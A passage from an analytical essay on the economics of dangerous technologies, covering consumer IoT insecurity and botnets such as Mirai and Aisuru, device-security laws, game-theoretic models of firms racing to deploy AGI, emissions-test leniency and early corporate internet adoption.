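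*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) reports an interview survey commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and carried out around the turn of 2024, shortly before new security rules took effect. It found that 30 of 33 makers knew about the rules. Makers and industry representatives generally thought the requirement for unique passwords was easy to meet, yet only 17 of the 33 makers already met it for all their products, and six said it did not apply to them. Some of the 394 companies approached refused to take part because they feared the consequences of showing that they did not comply, so they evidently knew, or at least suspected, that their products fell short.

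Some flaws do escape the makers' notice. Device companies build their products on chips that come with ready-made software, and they may not check what is in it. Boa, a web server program whose developers abandoned it in 2005, was still running on more than 500,000 internet-connected machines in July 2026, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a review by the internet-scanning company Censys. Each company in the supply chain can assume that another one has dealt with security. Buyers can't replace Boa because it is part of a sealed package that only the maker can update.

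The word "expected" therefore fits one part of what the makers believed. After 2016, a company that shipped a camera with a shared password had good reason to expect that criminals would hijack some of its cameras. It had less reason to expect that its own cameras would make a serious attack possible. The attack on Krebs used roughly a tenth of the devices in Mirai at the time, so if one small maker had secured all its products, the attacker could have used other companies' devices instead. In the decision rule, that maker's Δp and s were both close to zero. The argument is weaker for the largest makers. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design choices of a handful of companies had strongly shaped Mirai, and Dahua alone accounted for 36% of the infected devices that answered one type of scan.

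### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

The attacks of 2016 did not lead manufacturers to secure enough devices to prevent larger attacks. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai first identified in 2024, had infected an estimated 1 to 4 million machines by the third quarter of 2025. Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, measured traffic from it at up to 29.7 terabits per second. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* puts the record at the end of the year at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the attack that took down Krebs's site.

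In March 2026, police and prosecutors in the United States, Canada and Germany seized or disrupted the servers that controlled Aisuru and three other botnets. The four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

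The effect of the March police operation is uncertain. Cloudflare blocked 805 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the second quarter of 2026 and 251 in the third, and Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the operation may explain the fall. The timing fits poorly, however, because the number had first risen sixfold in the three months after the operation, from 130 in the first quarter. The first-quarter figure is the first-half total of 935 (Cloudflare, 2026) minus the 805 attacks in the second quarter.

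Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers remained after the police operation, but within four months the number of known servers had grown to more than twice its earlier level. The count relies on public reports, so it is a more reliable guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The police had removed servers, but the vulnerable devices were still in people's homes, where new operators could find them.

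The old methods also still work. *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (IntelFusions, December 2026) describes a growing botnet that spreads through weak Telnet passwords and a router flaw known since 2018. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

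### Rules and labels

Britain first tried a voluntary code of practice in 2018. Since 29 April 2024, the law has required makers of consumer devices to stop using shared, guessable passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. It sets no minimum period for updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

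A regulator can fine a company for selling a camera with a forbidden password without having to show whose camera took part in an attack, as a victim who sues must do. The company then pays for skipping the precaution, even if it would never have paid for any of the harm.

*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of what makers have done. Every year since 2018, Copper Horse has checked whether makers of popular devices around the world publish a way to report security flaws. The share that do has risen from 9.7% to 40.5%, or 199 of 491 makers. Only 27.7% also say when someone who reports a flaw can expect a response, which British law requires.

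The share that met both conditions more than doubled in 2024, the year the law took effect, and some makers now mention the law in their policies. But the longer trend suggests that the law had less effect than one might expect. In 2022, Copper Horse extended the existing trend to predict a share of a little under 40% for 2025, and the actual share was almost exactly that. The predicted and actual figures are not fully comparable, because the sample grew considerably in 2023 and the share dropped that year. The law may have offset the addition of less careful companies.

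The evidence from shops is stronger. Panesar and colleagues looked at the most popular device makers at 15 retailers and found that at three British retailers, every one had a policy for reporting security flaws. The law applies to shops as well as makers, and a large shop has a reputation and assets to lose. But a published contact is only a rough sign of security, because it does not show that anyone reads the reports or that the cameras are safe.

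The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since September 2026, it has required makers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and it takes full effect in 2027, according to IoT Insider. It is too early to say how many makers comply.

The United States has chosen a voluntary security label for consumer devices. A label may help buyers who worry about their own privacy, but it doesn't change the decision of the buyer in the earlier example, who would have to pay $5 more to save $1.35. Makers with poor security can also leave the label off.

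### Devices and sellers beyond the rules

Critics of such laws can point out that importers, small sellers and old devices escape them. New companies are a large part of the problem. Of the 68 makers that Copper Horse added to its sample in 2025, only 16 gave people a way to report security flaws. Without these 68, the share of makers that did so would have been 43%. That year, 35 of the previous year's 458 makers dropped out of the sample because they had stopped selling connected devices or their websites had disappeared. A fine cannot deter a company that expects to close before the regulator finds it, and its customers are left with devices that nobody will update.

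Enforcement also depends heavily on manufacturers being truthful about their own compliance. British law requires a statement of compliance with each product but no independent test, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. DSIT found that 88% of the brands it examined sold through online marketplaces such as Amazon, where a regulator has far more sellers to check than among physical shops. The British regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, says the government is consulting on reforms that would hold marketplaces to the same product safety standards as physical shops.

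Old devices are harder to regulate. Australia's rules cover only products made on or after 4 March 2026, according to its Department of Home Affairs. Britain's rules also applied to older stock still on sale, and makers complained that they might have to scrap goods already in warehouses. Neither country's rules cover cameras that people have already installed, which can stay in use for years.

The victims and the devices are also often in different countries. In September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 41% of Mirai's infected devices, while half the targets that Antonakakis and colleagues later identified were in the United States. In the first half of 2026, Brazil was the largest source of the attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked. A British law cannot stop someone from using a camera in Brazil to attack a British website. It may help indirectly if makers find it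 cheaper to sell one secure model everywhere. However, some of the makers in DSIT's survey planned to sell their non-compliant stock outside Britain.

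## Competition and the cost of being second

The firm in the running example installs the dangerous technology only because it has rivals, but it still counts the $10 million it expects to lose in a disaster. Competition can remove that loss from the calculation too, if a disaster caused by a rival would hurt the firm just as much.

### Why the size of a shared disaster can drop out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, works this out for two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the technology is safe and earns V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each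 player D. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

The disaster term is the same in both lines. A player who expects the other to deploy will want to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(1 − 2S) · π · V > I

and D has disappeared. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

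Suppose the first firm to deploy takes the whole market and there is an 80% chance that the technology is safe. Deploying costs $10 billion, a disaster would cost each firm $200 billion, and a safe technology would earn the leader $40 billion. The leader expects to lose $18 billion (32 − 40 − 10). The follower earns nothing but is still exposed to the disaster, so it expects to lose $40 billion. Each firm therefore tries to be first, although both would break even if neither deployed. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the leader would expect to lose $378 billion and the follower $400 billion, so leading would still be better by $22 billion.

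How valuable the technology must be before someone deploys it depends on who is deciding:

| Who decides | Deploys when V exceeds |
|---|---|
| A firm sure that its rival will deploy if it does not | $12.5 billion |
| A firm without a rival | $62.5 billion |
| A planner who counts both firms' losses | $112.5 billion |

For any value between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion, firms race to deploy something on which even the winner expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the suicide region. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, emphasises that the region widens as the disaster gets worse. With D at $400 billion, it would reach $112.5 billion. Firms deploy above $12.5 billion in either case, so a worse disaster doesn't tempt more of them to deploy, but it does mean that they expect to lose money on more of those deployments.

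Racing also gives up the benefits of waiting. Tan assumes that research makes the technology safer, though more slowly as time goes on. If research halved the remaining danger every three and a half years, waiting seven years would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%. If the technology were still worth $40 billion by then, deploying it would bring the two firms a combined gain of $8 billion, compared with a combined loss of $58 billion if they deploy it today.

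Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If neither country launches a first strike, both survive, so the harm from a nuclear war still counts in each country's decision and discourages a strike. In the AGI race, a player who waits is no safer than one who deploys, because the other player's mistake would ruin both, so Δp in the decision rule is zero.

### What the result depends on

The cancellation is simple algebra, so any disagreement has to be about the assumptions behind it:

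- The rival is certain to deploy if the firm does not.
- A disaster costs the follower as much as the leader.
- The winner takes almost the whole market.
- The two players' technologies are equally dangerous. Safety improves with time, and nobody can buy more of it.
- Each player compares payoffs at a single moment and cannot react later to what the other does.

If the follower kept 40% of the market instead of losing all of it, a firm would hold off until V reached $62.5 billion rather than $12.5 billion. Tan supports the winner-takes-all assumption by arguing that the first AGI would dominate every rival, but does not measure the share a follower would keep.

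PFOA and insecure cameras do not fit the assumption that a disaster hurts both players equally. DuPont's pollution did not damage competing chemical companies, and a hijacked camera does not hurt other camera makers. DuPont and the makers of insecure cameras could ignore much of the harm because it fell on outsiders. Tan's players disregard a harm that would fall on themselves, which is more surprising and needs stronger assumptions.

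### When the rival might hold back

A firm is rarely certain what its rival will do. In the example, the follower expects to lose $40 billion if the rival deploys. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance of that, waiting costs it an expected $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion it would lose by leading. Below a 45% chance, the firm does better to wait.

The size of the disaster now matters again:

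| Cost of the disaster to each firm | Leading beats waiting if the chance that the rival deploys exceeds |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 45% |
| $400 billion | 72.5% |
| $2 trillion | 94.5% |

A firm that fears a $2 trillion disaster races to deploy only if it is almost sure that its rival will. Tan's result is therefore the limiting case in which the firm is certain. That outcome can still occur, because if each firm is convinced that the other will deploy, both deploy and their expectations are correct.

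Firms may also be able to see what their rivals do and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and ends once both have stopped. A firm continues while the percentage gain in its profits from a further step exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another year of development would raise profits by 8% and carry a 5% risk. As the risk rises, a firm eventually prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

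If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and, no longer facing a competitor that is improving, will find it best to stop too. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Each firm may then keep racing forever because the other does, which eventually makes disaster certain. Both firms also race until disaster strikes if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

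Faster news does not always help, though, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Suppose profits grow 10% a year if both firms race and 5% a year if both keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping pace when that risk exceeds 5% a year. Whether they do depends on the size of the risk. At low risk, they race. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better to change course.

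This contradicts Tan's conclusion that the size of the danger cannot deter anyone. The results differ because a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down and influence what its rival does next, while Tan's players can only go first or be overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh's model also shows why deterrence may fail in practice. A company that can develop a better system in secret and deploy it later can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has a stronger incentive to abandon restraint.

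This kind of restraint protects the firms much better than it protects everyone else. In the example with 10% and 5% growth, both firms would prefer to race at a 4% annual risk of disaster, or about one chance in three over ten years. The firms weigh that risk only against their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of society's losses would find it easier to hold back.

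### Believing oneself safer than the rival

Tan's basic model assumes that both players are equally likely to cause a disaster. But a firm may believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and Tan cites public remarks by the heads of several AI companies as examples. With S at zero, such a firm prefers to lead if

π_self · V − I + D · (π_self − π_rival) > 0

where π_self is the firm's estimate of the chance that its own technology is safe and π_rival is its estimate for the rival's. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the loss the firm expects to avert by deploying before somebody less careful does.

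The premium can be larger than the commercial prize. If the firm in the example thinks its own technology is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's is 75% likely, the premium is 5% of D ($200 billion), or $10 billion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the firm would want to go first even if the technology earned nothing. If D were $400 billion, the premium would be $20 billion. In this version of the model, fear of disaster speeds up the race because the firms that worry most about it have the strongest reason to deploy first.

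If a firm is safer than a rival that would otherwise deploy, the world is better off when the safer firm goes first. But two firms can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them can be right. A firm that is safer because it tests for longer may also lose that advantage if it shortens its tests to stay ahead. If rushing cut its chance of deploying safely from 80% to 70%, letting a rival with a 75% chance go first would have been safer.

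Tan is pessimistic about warning shots, which are limited accidents that alert people to a greater danger. An accident that only convinces firms that a disaster would be worse than they thought leaves the race unchanged, and it increases the saviour premium for any firm that thinks its technology is safer than a rival's. An accident could still slow the race by making the technology look less safe. If a firm's estimates of the chance that its own technology and its rival's are safe both fell from 80% to 50%, the value at which it deploys would rise only from $12.5 billion to $20 billion. If the firm came to doubt only its own technology, the saviour premium would turn into a $60 billion reason to wait, and the value would rise to $140 billion. A warning shot that cast doubt on the technology in general would therefore have a modest effect on the race, and Tan is probably right that it would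 matter more for the rules it led governments to impose.

### The liability that would close the gap

To bring D back into the decision, the leader has to pay something that the follower does not. Suppose the leader owes a penalty P, on top of its own losses, if its technology causes a disaster. It then prefers to lead if

(1 − 2S) · π · V > I + (1 − π) · P

A regulator who wants firms to deploy only when a firm without rivals would do so must make the value at which they race at least as high as the value at which deployment breaks even:

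(I + (1 − π) · P) / (1 − 2S) ≥ (I + (1 − π) · D) / (1 − S)

When the winner takes everything, S is zero and the condition reduces to P ≥ D. In the example, a penalty of $200 billion raises the threshold from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion and eliminates the suicide region.

Tan's original version gives a different formula for the smallest sufficient penalty:

S · (I + (1 − π) · D) / (1 − S)

When S is zero, this formula gives a penalty of zero. That must be wrong, because firms that face no penalty race for any prize above $12.5 billion. The formula does not follow from the two thresholds Tan derives earlier in the paper. The error also appears in less extreme cases. If the follower kept a tenth of the market, the required penalty would be about $172 billion, but the printed formula gives $5.6 billion.

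The revised version replaces the formula with a penalty of 2D, or $400 billion in the example. This is twice as high because the revision applies the planner's standard, which counts the follower's losses as well as the leader's. The penalty still leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

No firm could pay such sums, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to collect them. The revision therefore proposes that the leader deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The required deposit would be smaller than the revision calculates, because a firm counts all of a deposit it is certain to lose but only a fifth of a penalty it has a 20% chance of paying. In the example, a deposit of $80 billion would be enough to make uncertified deployment as unattractive as the planner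 wants. But that is still twice what the technology would earn, and the scheme depends on the certificate being reliable.

Sharing the prize reduces the cost of being second. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the market would raise the race threshold to the planner's $112.5 billion. At 50%, neither firm would want to go first, even with a perfectly safe technology, because both would get the same share but only the leader would pay the $10 billion. The revision argues that too much delay is better than too little when the alternative might be global ruin, which is reasonable for an existential risk but much less so for an ordinary one.

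### The number of competitors

Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players, because D still drops out between each pair. But more players may change how each one behaves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms together put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

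They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, each firm has a positive expected payoff from someone achieving AGI. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, all firms have an equal chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $200 billion. With nine firms, each expects a gain of about $10.6 billion from the prize and a loss of $10 billion from the disaster. With ten, the expected gain falls to $9.5 billion, but the expected loss stays the same because a disaster costs each firm $200 billion however many are racing. In the full model, the danger also grows with the number of firms, so it takes fewer firms for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain.

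A firm that quit at that point would lose its chance at the prize and still face the disaster, so its expected loss would rise from $0.5 billion to $10 billion. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the work published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), saying that firms affected by the catastrophe either way may as well take part and hope to win.

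The critical number of competitors also affects whether it helps to limit firms' resources, such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market has more or fewer competitors than the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, extra resources may improve safety, because firms can invest in both speed and safety. A regulator who restricted resources in such a market might delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that it may be better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. That would leave a few firms with a great deal of power, which the comparison of speed and safety does not take into account.

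Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and passing an unknown threshold threatens them all. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The player most willing to take risks determines how far the activity can go, and in equilibrium the others match that player.

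Polborn co-wrote both papers, so the difference comes from what firms choose in each model, not from a general disagreement about competition. In one model they choose how to split a budget, and in the other how far to push. In both, rivalry creates danger that a single firm would not. The effect of going from three firms to ten is much less settled, and a policy that relied on a particular number would have weak support.

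### Releasing too early and waiting too long

A firm can also benefit from a rival's early release, which shows whether the technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Each firm pays for part of the damage its own product causes. A firm that releases early has a first-mover advantage, meaning it keeps a larger share of the market when a rival arrives later. This might happen because user data improves its product, or because switching is expensive or inconvenient for customers.

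Even without competition, a firm may release at the wrong time. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm's incentives match society's only if the ratio of customers' gains to the firm's profit equals the ratio of outsiders' damage to the damage the firm pays for. In the running example, outsiders bear nineteen dollars of damage for every dollar the firm bears, so customers would have to gain nineteen dollars for every dollar of profit. If the firm kept only 2.2% of the total gain, as Nordhaus estimated for the average innovator, customers would gain about forty-four dollars for every dollar of profit, and a firm without rivals would be too cautious.

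Competition can push firms the other way. In an example with invented numbers, two firms use the same underlying model, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe. There is an 80% chance that they are safe, and testing always reveals whether they are. If they are safe, firms that enter at the same time each earn $5 million per period. A firm that enters alone earns $5 million in the first period and $8 million in the second, while the latecomer earns $2 million. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays $24 million, so releasing early loses an expected $0.8 million in the first period.

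| Expected profit of a firm that | If its rival waits | If its rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and tests | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Releases early | $5.6 million | $3.2 million |

Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both do. They end up with $3.2 million each instead of $4 million, and the public faces a 20% chance of an accident that testing would have prevented.

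A smaller prize for going first can produce a different kind of race. If the early firm earned $5.5 million instead of $8 million in the second period, releasing early against a patient rival would bring $3.6 million, less than the $4 million from waiting. But a firm that expected its rival to release early would do the same, because it would earn $3.2 million by releasing early and only $1.6 million by waiting. Both waiting and both releasing early are therefore stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by fear of missing out. They find that a rival's release makes a firm more eager to release early when it would learn more from private testing than from watching the rival.

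The race is more likely when the two products are more alike, because a head start is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and products built on the same foundation tend to succeed or fail together.

When private testing is poor, similarity can also cause the opposite problem, in which competition produces too little early use. Suppose the first of two firms to try a technology on the market would lose an expected $5 million, but the trial would show whether the technology is safe and give each firm an expected $4 million later. Each firm waits for the other, because going first would leave it $1 million worse off, even though together they would gain $3 million. The example fits Gans's argument that society sometimes learns about harms only by using a technology.

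Choi and colleagues find that firms typically race when the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe. As the danger rises, firms become too slow to enter, and at high enough danger nobody enters early, whether the firms compete or cooperate. Greater danger deters firms in this model because a firm that waits avoids liability for an unsafe product, whereas the follower in Tan's model suffers the full disaster anyway. Choi and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for harms that fall mainly on the firm that released the product and its customers, while Tan's is more realistic for a catastrophe that would destroy both firms.

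Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability so that firms' joint interests match society's, then reducing first-mover advantages and firms' reliance on the same technology. They acknowledge that governments may have few ways to do the latter and that direct rules on risky releases may be necessary.

### When accidents hurt the firm that has them

Competition can also make firms safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers several firms that compete for customers and use the same company's language model, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot may give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty. Each agency can reduce such errors by collecting data and training the model further.

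Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a safer firm has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. In an example based on Tsoy's equations, two firms sell similar products and earn $45.9 million each. A $10 million safety investment would cut a firm's costs per sale by an eighth. If only one firm invests, its profit before paying for the investment rises to $59.6 million, and its rival's falls to $41.0 million. The investment is worth making for that firm, although the two firms together gain only $8.7 million from it, less than the $10 million it costs.

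The rival then has good reason to invest too, because investing raises its profit, before the cost of the investment, from $41.0 million to $53.9 million. After paying that cost, each firm has $43.9 million, less than it started with. This is also a race, but the firms compete to be safer, and their customers get safer chatbots and lower prices.

The company that supplies the model has weaker incentives to invest in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little. The firms closest to the customer may be working hard to correct errors that the supplier could have prevented for all of them at lower cost. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a strict one lowers profits and might slow adoption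 or drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. The result also depends on accidents costing the firm money. That is plausible for a travel agency whose customer complains, but less so for a company like DuPont, whose neighbours did not know what was in their water, or for a camera maker whose customers never learn that their cameras have attacked a website.

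### Car emissions tests

Customers may prefer the harmful version of a service. In New York State, privately owned garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. Owners want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly affects other people, so a garage can attract customers by being lenient, for example by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which may explain their leniency, since a disappointed owner can easily go to another garage next time. The researchers also found signs that new garages used leniency to break into the market.

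The study compares garages under existing levels of competition, which were not randomly assigned, so neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. A high pass rate also does not prove that any particular garage cheated. Still, differences between neighbourhoods alone cannot easily explain why garages lose customers after a failed test, and that kind of pressure would lead a garage to cheat.

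The garages resemble the firm in the running example, except that the harm from each lenient test is small and nearly certain. In the decision rule, L is large because a garage that refuses to cheat loses a customer, and Δp is small because the car may pass somewhere else anyway. This does not require the winner-takes-all assumptions that Tan needs. New York also limited what garages could charge for the test, which left them fewer legal ways to compete. Bennett and colleagues expect leniency to be a particular problem where price competition is restricted, so the effect may be weaker where an honest firm can win customers with a lower price.

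## How companies joined an insecure internet

Companies that connected their offices to the internet in the 1990s put their own files, money and trade secrets at risk, whereas the maker of an insecure camera can ignore the harm because it falls mostly on strangers. Connecting early did not win these companies a dominant position. They connected quickly even though experts had published warnings before most companies were online.

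### What a manager could have known

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and government laboratories. On 2 November a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from one computer to another. The worm guessed passwords, as Mirai would 28 years later, and exploited flaws in two common programs. It also used a convenience feature that let computers on a local network log in to each other without a password.

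By the next morning the worm had infected thousands of machines. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, cites press accounts of 6,000 infections and a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000. The researcher estimated losses of $100,000 to $10 million.

The worm destroyed no files. Programmers at Berkeley published repairs by the end of the next day, and most sites had removed the worm within two days. A manager could reasonably have concluded that an attack was a nuisance that experts would soon clear up. But computer experts told GAO that a slightly different worm could have erased files, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. GAO also heard that several suppliers had not provided repairs more than a month later.

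The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) said that the country had been "remarkably lucky" and that its luck would probably soon run out, because it had depended on the absence of attackers who were both capable and motivated. Its chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* cites a survey in which only 17% of Fortune 1000 sites used network security systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990), the report's expert committee considered American industry virtually oblivious to the danger. If so, many firms did not yet expect harm, even though warnings were available.

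From 1996, firms also had figures on losses. The Computer Security Institute, an association of security professionals, surveyed large organisations every year with the FBI. The table combines the institute's *CSI/FBI 2000 Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2000) with the next year's results, from its *Financial Losses Due to Internet Intrusions, Trade Secret Theft* (2001).

| Survey year | Organisations that gave a figure | Total losses | Average loss |
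|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 249 | $100 million | $402,000 |
| 1998 | 241 | $137 million | $568,000 |
| 1999 | 163 | $124 million | $759,000 |
| 2000 | 273 | $266 million | $973,000 |
| 2001 | 186 | $378 million | $2,031,000 |

The averages are a poor guide to a typical firm's losses. In 2000 the institute sent out 4,284 questionnaires, and only 273 organisations, about 6%, put a figure on their losses. A few large thefts also dominate the totals. In 2001, theft of confidential business information from 34 respondents made up 40% of all reported losses. It was easy to get alarming numbers from such data. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms Intensify Battle Against Computer Crime* quotes an estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year nationwide, when the respondents' own losses came to $124 million.

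Even a manager who believed the averages might not have been frightened. Of the organisations that disclosed their income in 2000, 43% took in more than $1 billion a year. For a company of that size, a loss of $973,000 is less than 0.1% of revenue.

The staff who answered the survey also did not decide whether their companies connected to the internet. The institute's director praised the survey as a tool for security staff struggling to get their chief executives' attention. The institute represented those staff, so it had an interest in presenting them as neglected, but the 17% figure from a decade earlier suggests the same problem.

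### How fast companies connected

The US National Science Foundation began to open the internet to commerce in 1992, according to Greenstein and Prince. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) measured how widely American businesses used it by the end of 2000, based on a commercial survey of 86,879 workplaces with more than 100 employees. The paper distinguished participation, which is basic use such as email and browsing, from enhancement, which is using the internet to change how the business works, for example by selling online.

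More than 88% of the workplaces participated, meaning they made basic use of the internet, but only 12.6% had adopted enhancement. Forman and colleagues call basic use "table stakes", the minimum a company needs to do business. Participation was high even in small cities and rural areas, though somewhat lower than elsewhere. The figures exclude workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, which were less likely to be online.

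Nearly all companies adopted basic internet use, which offered little advantage over rivals because everyone had it. Fewer adopted enhancement, the uses that did offer an advantage, though one might expect more to have done so if companies had mainly been competing for an edge. Forman and colleagues explain the gap by cost, since basic use was cheap and clearly useful, while enhancement was expensive and its benefits varied. Their data come from a single period, so they cannot be used to separate companies that connected because it was useful from those that feared being left out.

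Large organisations that knew about the attacks kept going online too. The share of respondents to the Computer Security Institute's surveys that sold through their websites rose from 30% in 1999 to 47% in 2001. Over the same two years, the share that named their internet connection as a frequent point of attack rose from 57% (IndustryWeek, *Computer Crime On The Rise*) to 70%. The respondents changed from year to year, but there is no sign that more attacks drove organisations offline.

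### Why staying out grew more expensive

A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and it becomes more useful as more people get one. Economists call this a network effect. In the decision rule, it increases L, the loss from staying out while others adopt, with each new adopter.

Suppose ten firms trade with one another. Connecting to the internet would save each of them $1.5 million on post and telephone calls. The firm with the best protection expects attacks to cost it $1 million, the next expects $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. Every firm that connects moves its orders online, which costs each firm still offline $1 million in lost business.

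At first, only the best-protected firm connects. The second firm then compares $2.5 million (its saving plus the business it would lose by staying off) with $2 million of expected damage, and connects too. The third firm compares $3.5 million with expected damage of $3 million. The process continues until the tenth firm connects to avoid losing $9 million of business, although it would not have connected for the $1.5 million saving alone. Firms connect even though none wins a dominant share of any market or needs to move first.

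Whether the ten firms gain overall depends on what the $1 million represents. If online orders merely replace paper orders that worked equally well, the firms save $15 million in total and expect $55 million of damage, so they are $40 million worse off. If each connection between two firms instead brings each of them a real gain of $1 million, they gain another $90 million and end up $50 million better off. That gain belongs in B, not L, and also counts in society's test. The firms make the same choices either way, so rapid adoption does not show that adopting was worthwhile. Email was faster than post, so the second case better describes most companies' experience, though probably not every company's.

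How fast the pressure to join a network grows depends on how the network's value rises with its size. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb, the total value rises with the square of the number of members. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains that he and two colleagues argued for a slower rise, in proportion to the number of members multiplied by its logarithm. When a network grows from 1,000 firms to 10,000, its value to each firm rises tenfold under Metcalfe's law but only by a third under Odlyzko's version. The pressure to join still grows under his version, but much more gradually.

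### Why the software was insecure

Software companies, unlike their customers, were often competing for a dominant position. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives three reasons why a seller that gets ahead tends to stay ahead: a program is worth more when more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch. Anderson argues that the philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was therefore rational for software companies.

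Security could even make a product harder to sell. A new operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft released Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support, and why programmers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT.

The National Research Council's committee had heard similar complaints from sellers ten years earlier. The first company to introduce a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same features from every seller. Sybase, a database company, had spent five years developing a secure version of its product. Customers told sellers which security features they wanted but still bought products without them.

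Managers also had a personal reason to accept flawed software. Anderson observes that they often buy products they know to be flawed from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. A firm could therefore connect to the internet with poor software even if someone inside it knew about the flaws.

### What companies bought instead of staying out

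A company that could not secure its own computers could still put a firewall in front of them to filter traffic between its internal network and the internet. Odlyzko says in the interview that firewalls were originally a good way to protect trusted internal systems. They became less effective as companies linked their systems with those of suppliers and customers, and they cannot stop a fraudster who persuades an employee to hand over a password.

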